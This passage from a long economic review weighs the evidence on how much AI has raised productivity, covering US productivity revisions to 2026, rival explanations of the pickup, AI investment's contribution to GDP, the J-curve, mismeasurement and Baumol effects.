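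Bick and colleagues partly address this by starting in 2022 as well as 2019, since the later start avoids the most turbulent years. The association is stronger from 2022, which is some evidence that the pandemic is not the whole explanation. None of these studies reports the more direct test of adding a measure of how much of each industry's work people can do from home, multiplied by the country's preparedness. If β then shrank towards zero, remote work would be the better explanation.

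### Does preparedness just mean wealth?

Rich countries have better internet connections, more educated workers and more effective regulators, so an index built from these things partly measures wealth. *Global Automation Atlas*, a 2026 study of exposure to automation in different countries, found a correlation of 0.90 between its country-level pattern and the IMF index. It attributed part of that correlation to both reflecting a country's stage of development. Richer countries also adopt AI at higher rates, according to the St. Louis Fed's (2026) summary of *Mind the Gap*.

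The country effect removes any advantage that wealth gives to all industries alike, but not one that it gives mainly to finance or software, such as a large supply of graduates. Gambacorta and colleagues could have controlled for this by adding national income multiplied by exposure to the regression, but they report no such check. All four parts of their index give similar results, but wealth could explain this too, because each part is higher in rich countries.

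Bick and colleagues measure AI use directly instead of relying on the index, but differences in management could still distort their estimates. They cite British data from 2023 in which 20% of the best-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth. If an industry is better managed in one country than elsewhere, neither the country effect nor the industry effect will remove that difference.

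### Too few comparable countries

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Sadun, in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, contrasts an American survey of managers, which covered AI used to produce goods and services, with a European survey of IT specialists, which covers any business use. In Europe, the broader question gives a figure five times as high as the narrower one. A regression that combined numbers from different surveys would reflect differences between questionnaires as much as differences between countries.

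Sadun calls for surveys that ask the same questions in many countries and follow the same firms over time. For now, Bick and colleagues have to leave the United States and Britain out of their 29-country regression. Of the seven countries where they surveyed workers, these two have the highest AI use.

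## The rise in American productivity and its rival explanations

The United States is the best place to look for an effect of AI on a whole economy. Its workers use AI heavily, its companies make many of the leading models, and its output per hour has grown faster in recent years than in the 2010s. Economists broadly agree that growth picked up but disagree about how much of the increase AI caused.

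### The latest figures

On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of labour productivity growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). This is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the three months and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, slightly more than the 2.1% BLS first published.

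Quarterly rates vary too much to show a trend. Productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the estimate Quartz (2026) reported in June, and 2.1% in the second. Annual averages are steadier, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises those too. The next table comes from the November release of its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP.

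| Year | Growth of output per hour, earlier estimate | Revised estimate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.3% |

American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but no higher than the average since 1947. The recent pace looks fast mainly because growth was so slow in the 2010s.

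The size of the pickup depends on which years an economist compares.

| Source | Recent period | Earlier period | Pickup, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 2.2% (end of 2019 to Q3 2026) | 1.5% (2007–2019) | 0.7 |
| Syverson | about 2.2% (since mid-2022) | about 1.5% (2010s) | 0.7 |
| San Francisco Fed | 2.5% (Q1 2023 to Q2 2026) | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 1.0 |
| Kansas City Fed | about 2.5% (Q3 2022 to Q2 2025) | 1.2% (2010–2019) | 1.3 |

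The second row comes from an essay by University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the think tank Economic Innovation Group (2026). *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the San Francisco figures, and the last row comes from *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026). Even the smallest of these pickups would be a large effect for AI alone to have had, since it is more than twice what Morikawa expects AI to add in Japan.

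### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres itself counts towards GDP. Suppose American companies buy $100 billion worth of servers, of which $70 billion worth are imported. Investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $70 billion of imports and GDP rises by $30 billion.

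The $30 billion pays for American work such as designing, assembling and installing the servers. If the people who do this work produce as much per hour as the average worker, output and hours rise together and the country's productivity doesn't change.

The imported servers add nothing to GDP in the year companies buy them, but they join the American capital stock along with the rest. Once they are running, all $100 billion counts towards capital deepening in the growth-accounting equation.

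Since the national accounts have no line for AI, Soto and colleagues approximate AI investment with four categories: software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment. For each one they calculate, in essence:

**contribution to GDP growth = category's share of GDP × its annualised real growth**

If computer equipment is 1% of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 40%, it contributes 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If computer imports are 0.8% of GDP and grow just as fast, they subtract 0.32 points, leaving 0.08. The full formula includes a small correction for compounding.

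Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the imports, because households buy some imported computers for themselves. They estimate the share that goes to investment from the share of capital goods in all imported capital and consumer goods. If that share is 60%, they subtract 0.19 points instead of 0.32, and the contribution comes out at 0.21. This probably overstates AI's contribution at the moment, because the method subtracts too little when the growth in imports consists mostly of servers, which households don't buy.

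The categories are also imprecise, because they include ordinary office computers and power equipment for factories but leave out the communication equipment inside data centres. Adding up the technology companies' own capital spending would be no better. At Amazon, the largest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025.

With these limits, Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from early 2025 to early 2026. The net contribution varied a lot between quarters because a surge of imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

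### Did AI supply a third of growth?

In August 2026 news outlets reported that AI was responsible for about a third of American economic growth. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) took the figure from the Wall Street Journal, which got it from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. The Journal described three ways AI was lifting the economy: technology companies were buying computing equipment, data-centre projects were creating construction work, and rising AI shares were making households richer, so they spent more.

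All three are effects of spending. A retired teacher who books a cruise because her AI shares have gone up adds to demand, but she hasn't used AI to produce anything. The claim could be true even if AI has had no effect on productivity.

PYMNTS doesn't report how Oxford Economics treated imports, which can greatly change the estimate of AI's share of growth. If GDP grows by $150 billion in the year of the server purchase, dividing the $100 billion of investment by total growth gives AI a two-thirds share. Subtracting the imports first reduces that share to a fifth. The investment firm Apollo put AI's share at 65% in November 2026, but that figure is comparable with Oxford's only if both count the same kinds of spending and treat imports the same way.

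AI's share of growth also depends on the rest of the economy. If AI contributes 0.8 percentage points and GDP grows by 2.4%, its share is a third. If other industries then slow and GDP growth falls to 1.2%, AI's share doubles to two-thirds even though its contribution hasn't changed. Revisions to GDP can also change the share. The government has raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. Anyone who had credited AI with a third of the original figure would have to cut the share to about a quarter, unless the revision also raised AI's contribution.

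Even a correctly calculated share doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. In the example, the economy would have grown by 1.6% only if every electrician, builder and dollar of credit that went into data centres would otherwise have stood idle. If half of them had gone into housing or factories instead, growth without AI would have been 2.0%. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, made this objection to the Journal: "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged."

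With less spending on data centres, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, might also have kept interest rates lower, and people would then have borrowed more for houses and cars. Reuters reported that the Fed was expected to raise its rate in December 2026. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics is probably right that the economy would be "running cooler" without the investment boom, but it would probably lose less than a third of its growth.

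### Brynjolfsson: the gains have begun

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the productivity figures already show gains from AI. heise's *Economically significant* reports his argument from early 2026 that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, double the average of the previous ten years, because investments in AI were starting to pay off. This fits the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock.

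The argument depends heavily on 2025 being a turning point, but later official figures make that look less likely. The BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.3% in 2025, down from 3.2% in 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models were worse.

Annual averages can hide a recent change, however. The 2024 figure compares the whole of 2024 with the whole of 2023, so much of it reflects growth between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used a measure that avoids this problem. According to Alex Imas's review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), Furman calculated in early 2026 that productivity had grown by 2.8% over the latest year and by an average of 2.5% a year over the latest two. Growth had therefore risen from about 2.2% to 2.8%, as Brynjolfsson's account requires. By the third quarter of 2026 the yearly rate had fallen to 2.4%, although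 more people were using AI.

Brynjolfsson may still be right that AI contributed to the growth. But the timing alone doesn't establish this, since the revised figures show no steady acceleration as AI spread.

### Federal Reserve staff: the pickup came too early

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think most of the rise in productivity growth came before generative AI was in wide use and so has older causes. They published the paper in November 2026 but finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

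Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, but says it could be contributing now.

A rough calculation supports this doubt. If productivity growth rose by 0.7 points a year from mid-2022, productivity was about 1% above its previous trend by early 2024. An official survey found that firms using AI then employed 9% of workers. For AI to explain the whole 1%, those firms would have had to become about 11% more productive, nearly three times the gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for European adopters. The required gain may be smaller, because some employees used chatbots without their employers counting it as AI use. Even so, AI is unlikely to explain most of the early pickup.

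The objection is weaker for later years. In late 2024 American workers reported time savings from AI that could have raised national productivity by up to 1.1%, and by mid-2026 the potential gain was about 1.7%. AI could therefore have sustained an acceleration that began for another reason. If a burst of post-pandemic growth faded in 2024 just as AI's contribution grew, total growth would have looked steady.

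### Furman: about half a point in all

Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between these two. According to Imas, Furman came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March 2026 that the national figures reflected a boost from AI. In July Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that American productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI may have added about half a percentage point to that growth in total.

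Furman's estimate is cumulative, meaning that the level of productivity is about 0.5% higher than it would be without AI. If all of that gain built up from the start of 2023, AI added about 0.14 points to annual productivity growth, a small part of the pickup of 0.7 points or more.

According to Furman's earlier work, American productivity in early 2026 was 2.2% above the path that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. AI would account for a little under a quarter of that difference if the forecast was otherwise accurate.

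Furman gave Yicai no calculation for the half point, but the figure is plausible when compared with other evidence. If it is right, a little under a third of the potential gain from workers' time savings has turned into output. The figure is about twice the effect that American executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues for the past three years.

Another survey of executives gives a higher estimate. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find that AI use in American firms is widespread but shallow. According to Imas's summary of their research, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives believed the gains were larger than their firms' revenue implied. If the revenue figures are right, AI contributed more in 2025 alone than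 Furman attributes to it for the whole period since 2019. However, some of the added revenue may have come at rivals' expense.

Furman expects much larger gains to come, with productivity growth rising from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, because most firms have barely started using AI. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot, while others have hired people to work out what to do with it and are less productive for now.

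### Mihov: no gain in TFP

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP and so was no "AI miracle". He said TFP had fallen in 2026, which means that the same workers with the same equipment were producing less.

The claim about 2026 is out of date. When Mihov spoke in July, the weak first quarter dominated the year's figures. Since then, BLS has raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1% and reported 4.9% for the third. If inputs are unchanged, higher output raises TFP by the same amount.

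The claim about 2024 and 2025 is harder to judge because the result depends heavily on how fast capital grew. Capital earns about 47% of business income in the United States. If output per hour grows by 2.3% and capital per hour by 2%, capital deepening contributes 0.9 points and leaves 1.4 points for TFP and a better workforce. If capital per hour grows by 4%, only 0.4 points are left, and a modest improvement in the workforce could account for all of that.

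Other economists do find some TFP growth. Syverson writes that the recent pattern in labour productivity also holds for TFP. The San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 of the 2.5 points of yearly growth since early 2023 to investment and heavier use of resources, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP and the workforce. The Fed's estimate covers a longer period than Mihov's, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but the Fed's and Syverson's findings make it unlikely that TFP has contributed nothing to the pickup.

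AI could have raised productivity even if TFP growth were zero, because gains from AI software that firms buy can count as capital deepening. A new data centre can even lower TFP while its servers are half-used, because they already count as capital but produce little.

The disagreement matters for interest rates. If productivity is rising quickly, the economy can grow faster without causing inflation, and the Fed has more room to cut rates. Fed chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI had made workers "a bit more productive", Fortune (2026) reported. Mihov called it too optimistic to cut rates in the hope of an AI miracle.

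### What else could have raised output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists many influences on output per hour, including investment, the use of existing capacity, management and the make-up of the workforce. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern of productivity growth across years and industries.

| Possible cause | When growth should rise | Where it should rise most |
|---|---|---|
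| Workers and firms using AI | As use spreads, mostly from 2024 | Information, finance, professional services |
| Capital deepening | When new equipment comes into use | Industries that own a lot of equipment, including data centres |
| Heavier use of capacity | Soon after demand picks up, until capacity is full | Industries with growing orders |
| Post-pandemic reorganisation | From 2020 to about 2023, then fading | Industries that the pandemic disrupted |
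| New firms | A few years after the wave of start-ups | Industries with many start-ups |
| Shifts in the workforce | Whenever the share of low-paid or inexperienced workers falls | Industries that employ many of them |
| Data revisions | In whichever years statisticians revise | No particular industry |

The San Francisco Fed's breakdown attributes the largest part of the one-point pickup to investment and capacity. Together they contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022, so they account for roughly 0.6 points of the pickup. That leaves about 0.4 points for TFP and improvements in the workforce.

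Some of the 0.6 points should be attributed to AI, because some of the new capital is AI equipment. By 2025, spending on that equipment was large enough to stand out in the national investment figures. Many firms that use AI rent it from cloud companies, so the servers count as the cloud companies' capital. AI could therefore produce a lot of capital deepening in the cloud industry and almost none in the industries that use it.

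AI-related orders can also raise output per hour in factories with spare capacity, as with Japan's makers of chip equipment. But output per hour stops rising from this effect once the factories are full, and it falls back if the orders stop. This could explain one strong year of productivity growth more easily than four.

Syverson points out that more Americans changed jobs and started businesses as the country came out of the pandemic, at about the time productivity began to accelerate. When workers move to more productive firms, the level of productivity rises once, so the effect on growth should have faded by now. New firms can contribute to growth for longer because the successful ones take years to grow and replace weaker competitors.

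These causes fit the start of the acceleration better than AI does. But they become less convincing the longer the acceleration lasts, so Syverson thinks AI then becomes a more plausible driver.

Output per hour can rise because the mix of workers changes. Suppose an economy consists of a consultant who produces $100 an hour and a waiter who produces $40. If they work equal hours, output per hour is $70. If the waiter loses his job, output per hour rises to $100, even though the consultant works as before. Something like this happened in 2020, when productivity rose sharply and then fell back. Syverson thinks most of the spike came from changes in who was working and how fully firms used their resources.

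A milder version could be happening now. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has slowed the hiring of young workers. If firms hire fewer beginners, their average employee is more experienced, and output per hour rises even if no individual worker becomes more productive. AI would then have raised measured productivity by changing who is employed. Growth accounting should count this gain as an improvement in the workforce.

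In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Its estimate of output stayed the same, so measured productivity rose. This revision and a strong fourth quarter raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the extra 0.2 points a year add up to about 1.2%, more than twice Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution, though rounding may exaggerate the change.

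The revision for the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% of output per hour, over half of Furman's estimate. Revisions can easily create or hide an effect as small as AI's probably is, though they don't explain why productivity grew. This year's have mostly been upward, which makes it less likely that the whole pickup is an error.

All these comparisons assume that productivity growth would have stayed at its old rate of about 1.5% if nothing new had happened. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the old rate includes gains from earlier information technology, which are now fading. If those gains now add 0.3 points less to annual growth, AI would have to add 0.3 points just to keep growth where it was. AI's effect could then be larger than its share of the pickup suggests.

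### Which industries sped up

Industry figures give the AI explanation some support, but less than one would expect if AI were the main cause. Çakır Melek and Miller rank American industries by how much each added to national productivity growth between late 2022 and mid-2025. The top-ranked industries, which produce about 36% of value added, accounted for all the net growth. Among the rest, gains in some industries cancelled losses in others. In the 2010s growth was slower but more evenly spread.

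The four largest contributors to the rise were retail, information, real estate and rental, and professional and technical services. Two of these use a lot of AI. Retail uses little, but its productivity growth also sped up sharply, perhaps because the pandemic pushed shops to reorganise and sell more online.

Industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 percentage points faster a year. As with the European figures, this difference is far too large for AI alone to have caused, since it implies a gain of about 20% a year for each additional adopter. The more likely explanation is that industries such as software were already growing fast. In line with this, Soto and colleagues find that highly exposed industries have had faster productivity growth, but that the trends at high, medium and low exposure have all been fairly stable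 over time.

A better test is whether industries that use AI heavily add more to national growth than they used to. Çakır Melek and Miller find that AI use explains only about 3% of the variation between industries in how much their contributions changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers report using AI.

Syverson runs a similar comparison for 2019–2025 against 2007–2019 and finds a positive relationship that could be due to chance. Leaving out retail more than doubles it and makes chance a less likely explanation. With so few industries, a single outlier can determine the result. Syverson acknowledges that there is no reason to drop retail other than that it doesn't fit the pattern.

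The latest quarter's figures show no sign that AI-related orders have made factories more efficient. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at a 4.9% rate in the whole business sector but fell at a 0.5% rate in manufacturing. BLS measures output differently for the two, so the gap is approximate.

### The information sector as a test

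The strongest case for AI as the explanation comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Output per worker in the whole economy rose by 2.2%.

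The sector's productivity has risen by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only the extra 6 percentage points of the 13.7% rise need explaining.

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but FRED's data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average American worker, so the sector accounts for about 7% of real output. The sector's extra 6 points of growth therefore add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth. This is probably an upper limit, because the sector's prices have fallen relative to others and its share of output at today's prices is smaller.

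If AI caused the extra growth, software developers may be writing more code with it, or the sector may be selling more AI. Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. When such a company doubles its subscriptions without hiring many people, output per worker rises sharply, whether or not the subscribers become more productive.

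Data centres have a similar effect. Suppose 50 people run a data centre, and its owner installs a second hall of servers that the same 50 people can look after. Output per worker may nearly double, but the gain comes from capital deepening.

The details fit this explanation well. Within the information sector, Çakır Melek and Miller find that contributions to productivity growth have shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing, which includes software. The extra 6 points also seem too large an increase to come mainly from staff using AI. Executives in finance and high-skill services put AI's effect on their firms at about 0.8% in 2025 and expected a little over 2% in 2026.

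Staff cuts are another possibility. Mihov argues that technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse to let them go. A company that cuts 5% of its staff without losing output becomes about 5% more productive per worker, with or without AI. But such cuts should have raised productivity most in 2023 and 2024, so they are a less natural explanation for a jump in 2026.

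Computer systems design, the business of writing software and setting up systems for clients, may be a better place to look for gains from using AI. It is classified under professional services, not information, and its firms employ many programmers but own few of the big data centres. Çakır Melek and Miller find that it was among the main sources of growth within professional services up to mid-2025. Such growth would follow if AI were making programmers more productive, but rising demand for help installing AI could have had the same effect. Separate TFP figures for data centres, software publishers and systems designers would help distinguish the effects of selling AI from those of using it, because TFP excludes the contribution of the new servers.

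## Why the measured effects are small: the competing explanations

AI speeds up many individual tasks by 10 to 65%, but most estimates put its effect on a whole country's productivity so far at less than 2%. Even in the United States, where productivity growth has picked up, economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. The national effect is smaller partly because people use AI for only a small share of their work. But countries also seem to gain less than workers' reported time savings would imply. Economists have several explanations for this, and more than one could be right.

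### Gains that take time

In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist behind growth accounting, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

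Productivity gains from computers did eventually come. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) put productivity growth at 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. One reason for the delay was that computers were still scarce. Their share of American firms' equipment reached its long-run level of about 5% only in the late 1980s, double the share ten years earlier. Firms also had to retrain staff and reorganize their work. The benefits of investing in information technology were small after one year and peaked after about seven.

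Electricity took longer. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power driving machinery in American factories. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors supplied about 78%, according to Devine (1983).

At first, many factories used electric motors to turn shafts that drove groups of machines, much as steam engines had. The old buildings still worked, so replacing them wouldn't have paid. In the 1920s firms built new factories with a separate motor on each machine. They could then lay out the machines on a single floor in the order the work required, and change one part of the plant without stopping all of it.

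David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used. But David and Wright attribute only part of the speedup to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s factory wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer.

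Daly (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, thinks many firms now use AI the way early factories used electric motors. Banks, for example, have AI review the documents in a loan application but leave the rest of the process as it was. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly also allows that generative AI may be useful without transforming the economy.

The obvious objection is that AI is spreading much faster than personal computers did. Personal computers began to appear in offices in the late 1970s, and in mid-1987 about one American worker in four used a computer, according to The New York Review of Books. Generative AI reached a similar share of workers within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that the share of firms in Europe using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years.

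Fast adoption doesn't remove the delay if reorganising is the slow part. A worker can open a chatbot without asking anyone, but a bank that wants to approve loans differently has to change jobs, rules and computer systems.

The historical comparison is also a poor guide to when AI will raise productivity growth. By Daly's count, electricity took nearly 100 years from the discoveries of the 1830s to raise productivity growth. Daly traces AI back to the 1940s and 1950s, so the same delay would put a boom in the 2030s or 2040s. Counting from the first commercial electric lighting in 1879, and from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would put it in the 2060s.

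A productivity boom can also be brief. After the computer boom, American productivity growth fell back to 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016. Hazan cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who blames weak competition, regulation and poor research incentives for the short life of the boom, which was largely confined to the United States.

If delay is the main explanation, firms' gains should grow in the years after they adopt AI, especially in firms that have reorganised. The gains should also spread to most industries, as productivity gains did in the 1920s. The evidence so far is mixed. Younger American factories that used more AI later grew faster, but the average Irish adopter's gain soon faded.

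### Investment that statisticians don't record

The productivity J-curve is a different kind of explanation. When employees spend a week working out how to use AI, they produce something of lasting value to their employer, a better way of working. Statisticians count the hours but not the new method, so measured productivity falls.

In this example, a firm's staff work the same total hours every year. In years 1 and 2, they spend 2% of those hours redesigning their work around AI. The value of the redesign equals the output lost to it, and it earns a return of 15% a year from the following year.

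| Year | Ordinary output | Value of redesign work | Total | Measured growth | Growth including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 | 98.0 | 2 | 100.0 | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 98.3 | 2 | 100.3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100.6 | 0 | 100.6 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 100.6 | 0 | 100.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In year 3 productivity appears to jump by 2.3%, mostly because people go back to their ordinary work. By year 4 the official figures show the correct gain of 0.6%, so their only error was in its timing.

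For TFP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error as:

**measured growth − true growth = (hidden capital's share of output × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)**

In symbols:

Ŝ − S* = (r₂K₂/Y)g_K₂ − (zI₂/Y)g_I₂

Ŝ is measured TFP growth and S* is true TFP growth. Hidden capital K₂ is the stock of unrecorded assets, such as new working methods, and r₂K₂ is what it earns in a year. Hidden investment I₂ is what firms add to that stock, and zI₂ is the value of that investment. Y is measured output, and each g is a growth rate.

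If hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% in a year, while hidden capital earns 1% of output and grows by 20%, measured TFP growth is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points too low. Once hidden investment stops growing, the 0.6 falls to zero, and measured growth is too high for as long as hidden capital keeps growing.

Hidden investment holds down measured growth only while it keeps rising. To hide the 0.3 points of annual growth that Morikawa expects from AI in Japan, people with a 40-hour week would have to spend about 7 minutes a week on redesign in the first year, 14 in the second and 22 in the third, ignoring any return on the earlier work. That seems possible, since American workers say AI saves them an average of 53 minutes a week. But there is little direct evidence of so much redesign. In the Danish survey, AI had created no new tasks for most chatbot users, and only about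 a quarter of the new work was fitting chatbots into the workplace.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) use the slowdown in American GDP growth from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017 as their test case. They calculate that hidden investment averaging $107 billion a year could account for it. This overstates how well the theory explains the slowdown, because a steady $107 billion a year lowers the level of measured output but does not keep slowing its growth. To do that, hidden investment would have had to rise by $107 billion every year.

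For 2017 alone, they estimate that each dollar of recorded AI investment would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it. They consider this plausible because an earlier study found that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with up to $12 of stock-market value. But they say AI was probably too small before 2017 to explain much of the slowdown.

The theory has better support from older technology. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would make the level of American TFP 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They infer that investment from share prices. If a firm's market value is much higher than the value of its recorded assets, the difference may be hidden capital. But it may also reflect monopoly power or investors' optimism, so an economist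 who applied the method to AI companies during a bubble would count their overvaluation as capital.

Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, describe what firms spend money on when they deploy AI. Firms have to connect it to old computer systems, meet security and data rules, and decide who checks its work and who handles exceptions. Many hire consultants or set up special teams to do this. Nomura and Tatsumi expect these costs to absorb part of the early gains, then fall as firms reuse what they have learned.

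Nomura and Tatsumi also warn of an error in the opposite direction from the J-curve, which could make measured TFP growth too high while AI is spreading. If a firm buys consulting to install AI and statisticians overestimate how much the price of consulting has risen, they will undercount how much consulting the firm received. What the firm produced with the uncounted consulting then looks like higher TFP. Nomura and Tatsumi don't estimate the size of this error, so it is unclear whether it is larger or smaller than the J-curve effect.

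Some of the effort that AI requires is not investment. Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday in which checking and correcting AI's output took up 37 to 40% of the time that AI saved. Firms have to repeat that work with every document, so it won't lead to a later rise in productivity. The initial loss of productivity among American manufacturers fits the J-curve, but some of it may have been disruption that built nothing of value, as when a plant makes fewer parts because its staff are struggling with a new system.

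Economists could settle much of this debate by recording how many hours employees spend redesigning work. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms where employees spend many hours on redesign should have low measured productivity now, and it should rise sharply when those hours fall, even if the firms use no more AI than before. If the gains are only delayed, counting the redesign as output would make little difference to today's productivity figures.

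### Output that statisticians miss

Statisticians may also fail to count some of what AI produces for customers. Suppose a household that used to pay $200 for tax help now gets equally good help from a free chatbot and spends the $200 on restaurant meals. GDP is unchanged, although the household now has both the meals and the tax help.

Quality improvements are just as easy to miss. If an architect uses AI to produce better designs at the same price, measured real output rises only if statisticians treat the improvement as a price cut. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) gives the example of AI that speeds up deliveries or answers customers immediately. If uncounted improvements like these added 1% a year to the real output of industries that produce 30% of GDP, measured annual growth would be 0.3 percentage points too low.

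That is as large as many estimates of AI's whole effect, but nobody has shown that the missing amount is anywhere near that large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, so missing output can explain a disappointing growth rate only if statisticians now miss more than they used to. Four studies of the slowdown after 2004 used different methods and data, and all found that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

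Free help from AI at home also has little effect on productivity at work. If a household uses AI to prepare its tax return, output per hour includes neither the return nor the time spent on it. AI could make people better off in this way without making any worker more productive.

An insurer can count the claims it settles, and a courier can count the parcels it delivers, but output in architecture or teaching is harder to measure. If AI sharply raises output per hour in insurance and delivery but apparently not in architecture or teaching, poor measurement is a likely reason. If the gains are small even where output is easy to count, something else must explain why.

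### Slow industries and bottlenecks

When one part of the economy becomes more productive, its prices usually fall and people may spend a smaller share of their income on its products. Industries that are hard to improve then make up more of the economy and slow its average growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who first studied it with William Bowen in the performing arts, where a string quartet needs as many players as it did 200 years ago.

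According to Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, farming has become so productive, and so small a part of the economy, that doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

Morikawa draws a warning about AI from Japan's IT manufacturing. The industry's output has grown so much that its share of GDP has risen enormously when measured at the prices of a fixed past year. But its products have become so cheap that its share has risen little at current prices. Morikawa expects that AI's contribution to growth could shrink in the same way each time statisticians update the prices they use.

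Suppose the industries best suited to AI make up 20% of an economy and become 10% more productive each year, while the rest don't improve. At first, AI adds 2 percentage points to annual growth. After about seven years, these industries' products cost half as much to make. If people buy no more of them than before, the industries' share of the economy has fallen to 11% and AI adds only 1.1 points, though an economist still using the old prices would report 2.

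The Baumol effect better explains why growth may not take off than why it is small today, because spending shares take years to shift and generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years.

Bottlenecks within firms can limit the gains from AI as soon as it is adopted. An insurance claim might require six hours of paperwork, which AI can speed up, and four hours of visits, which it can't. If AI makes the paperwork twice as fast, the claim takes seven hours instead of ten. Doubling the speed again saves only another hour and a half, and even instant paperwork would leave the four hours of visits. If separate staff make the visits and are already fully booked, faster paperwork doesn't let the insurer settle more claims. This could be one reason Korean workers' time savings did not correlate with the amount of work they did.

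Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, build such "weak links" into a model of the whole economy. In their model, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. If the 4% builds up from 2026, it adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. In a later draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) warn that the numbers may still change.

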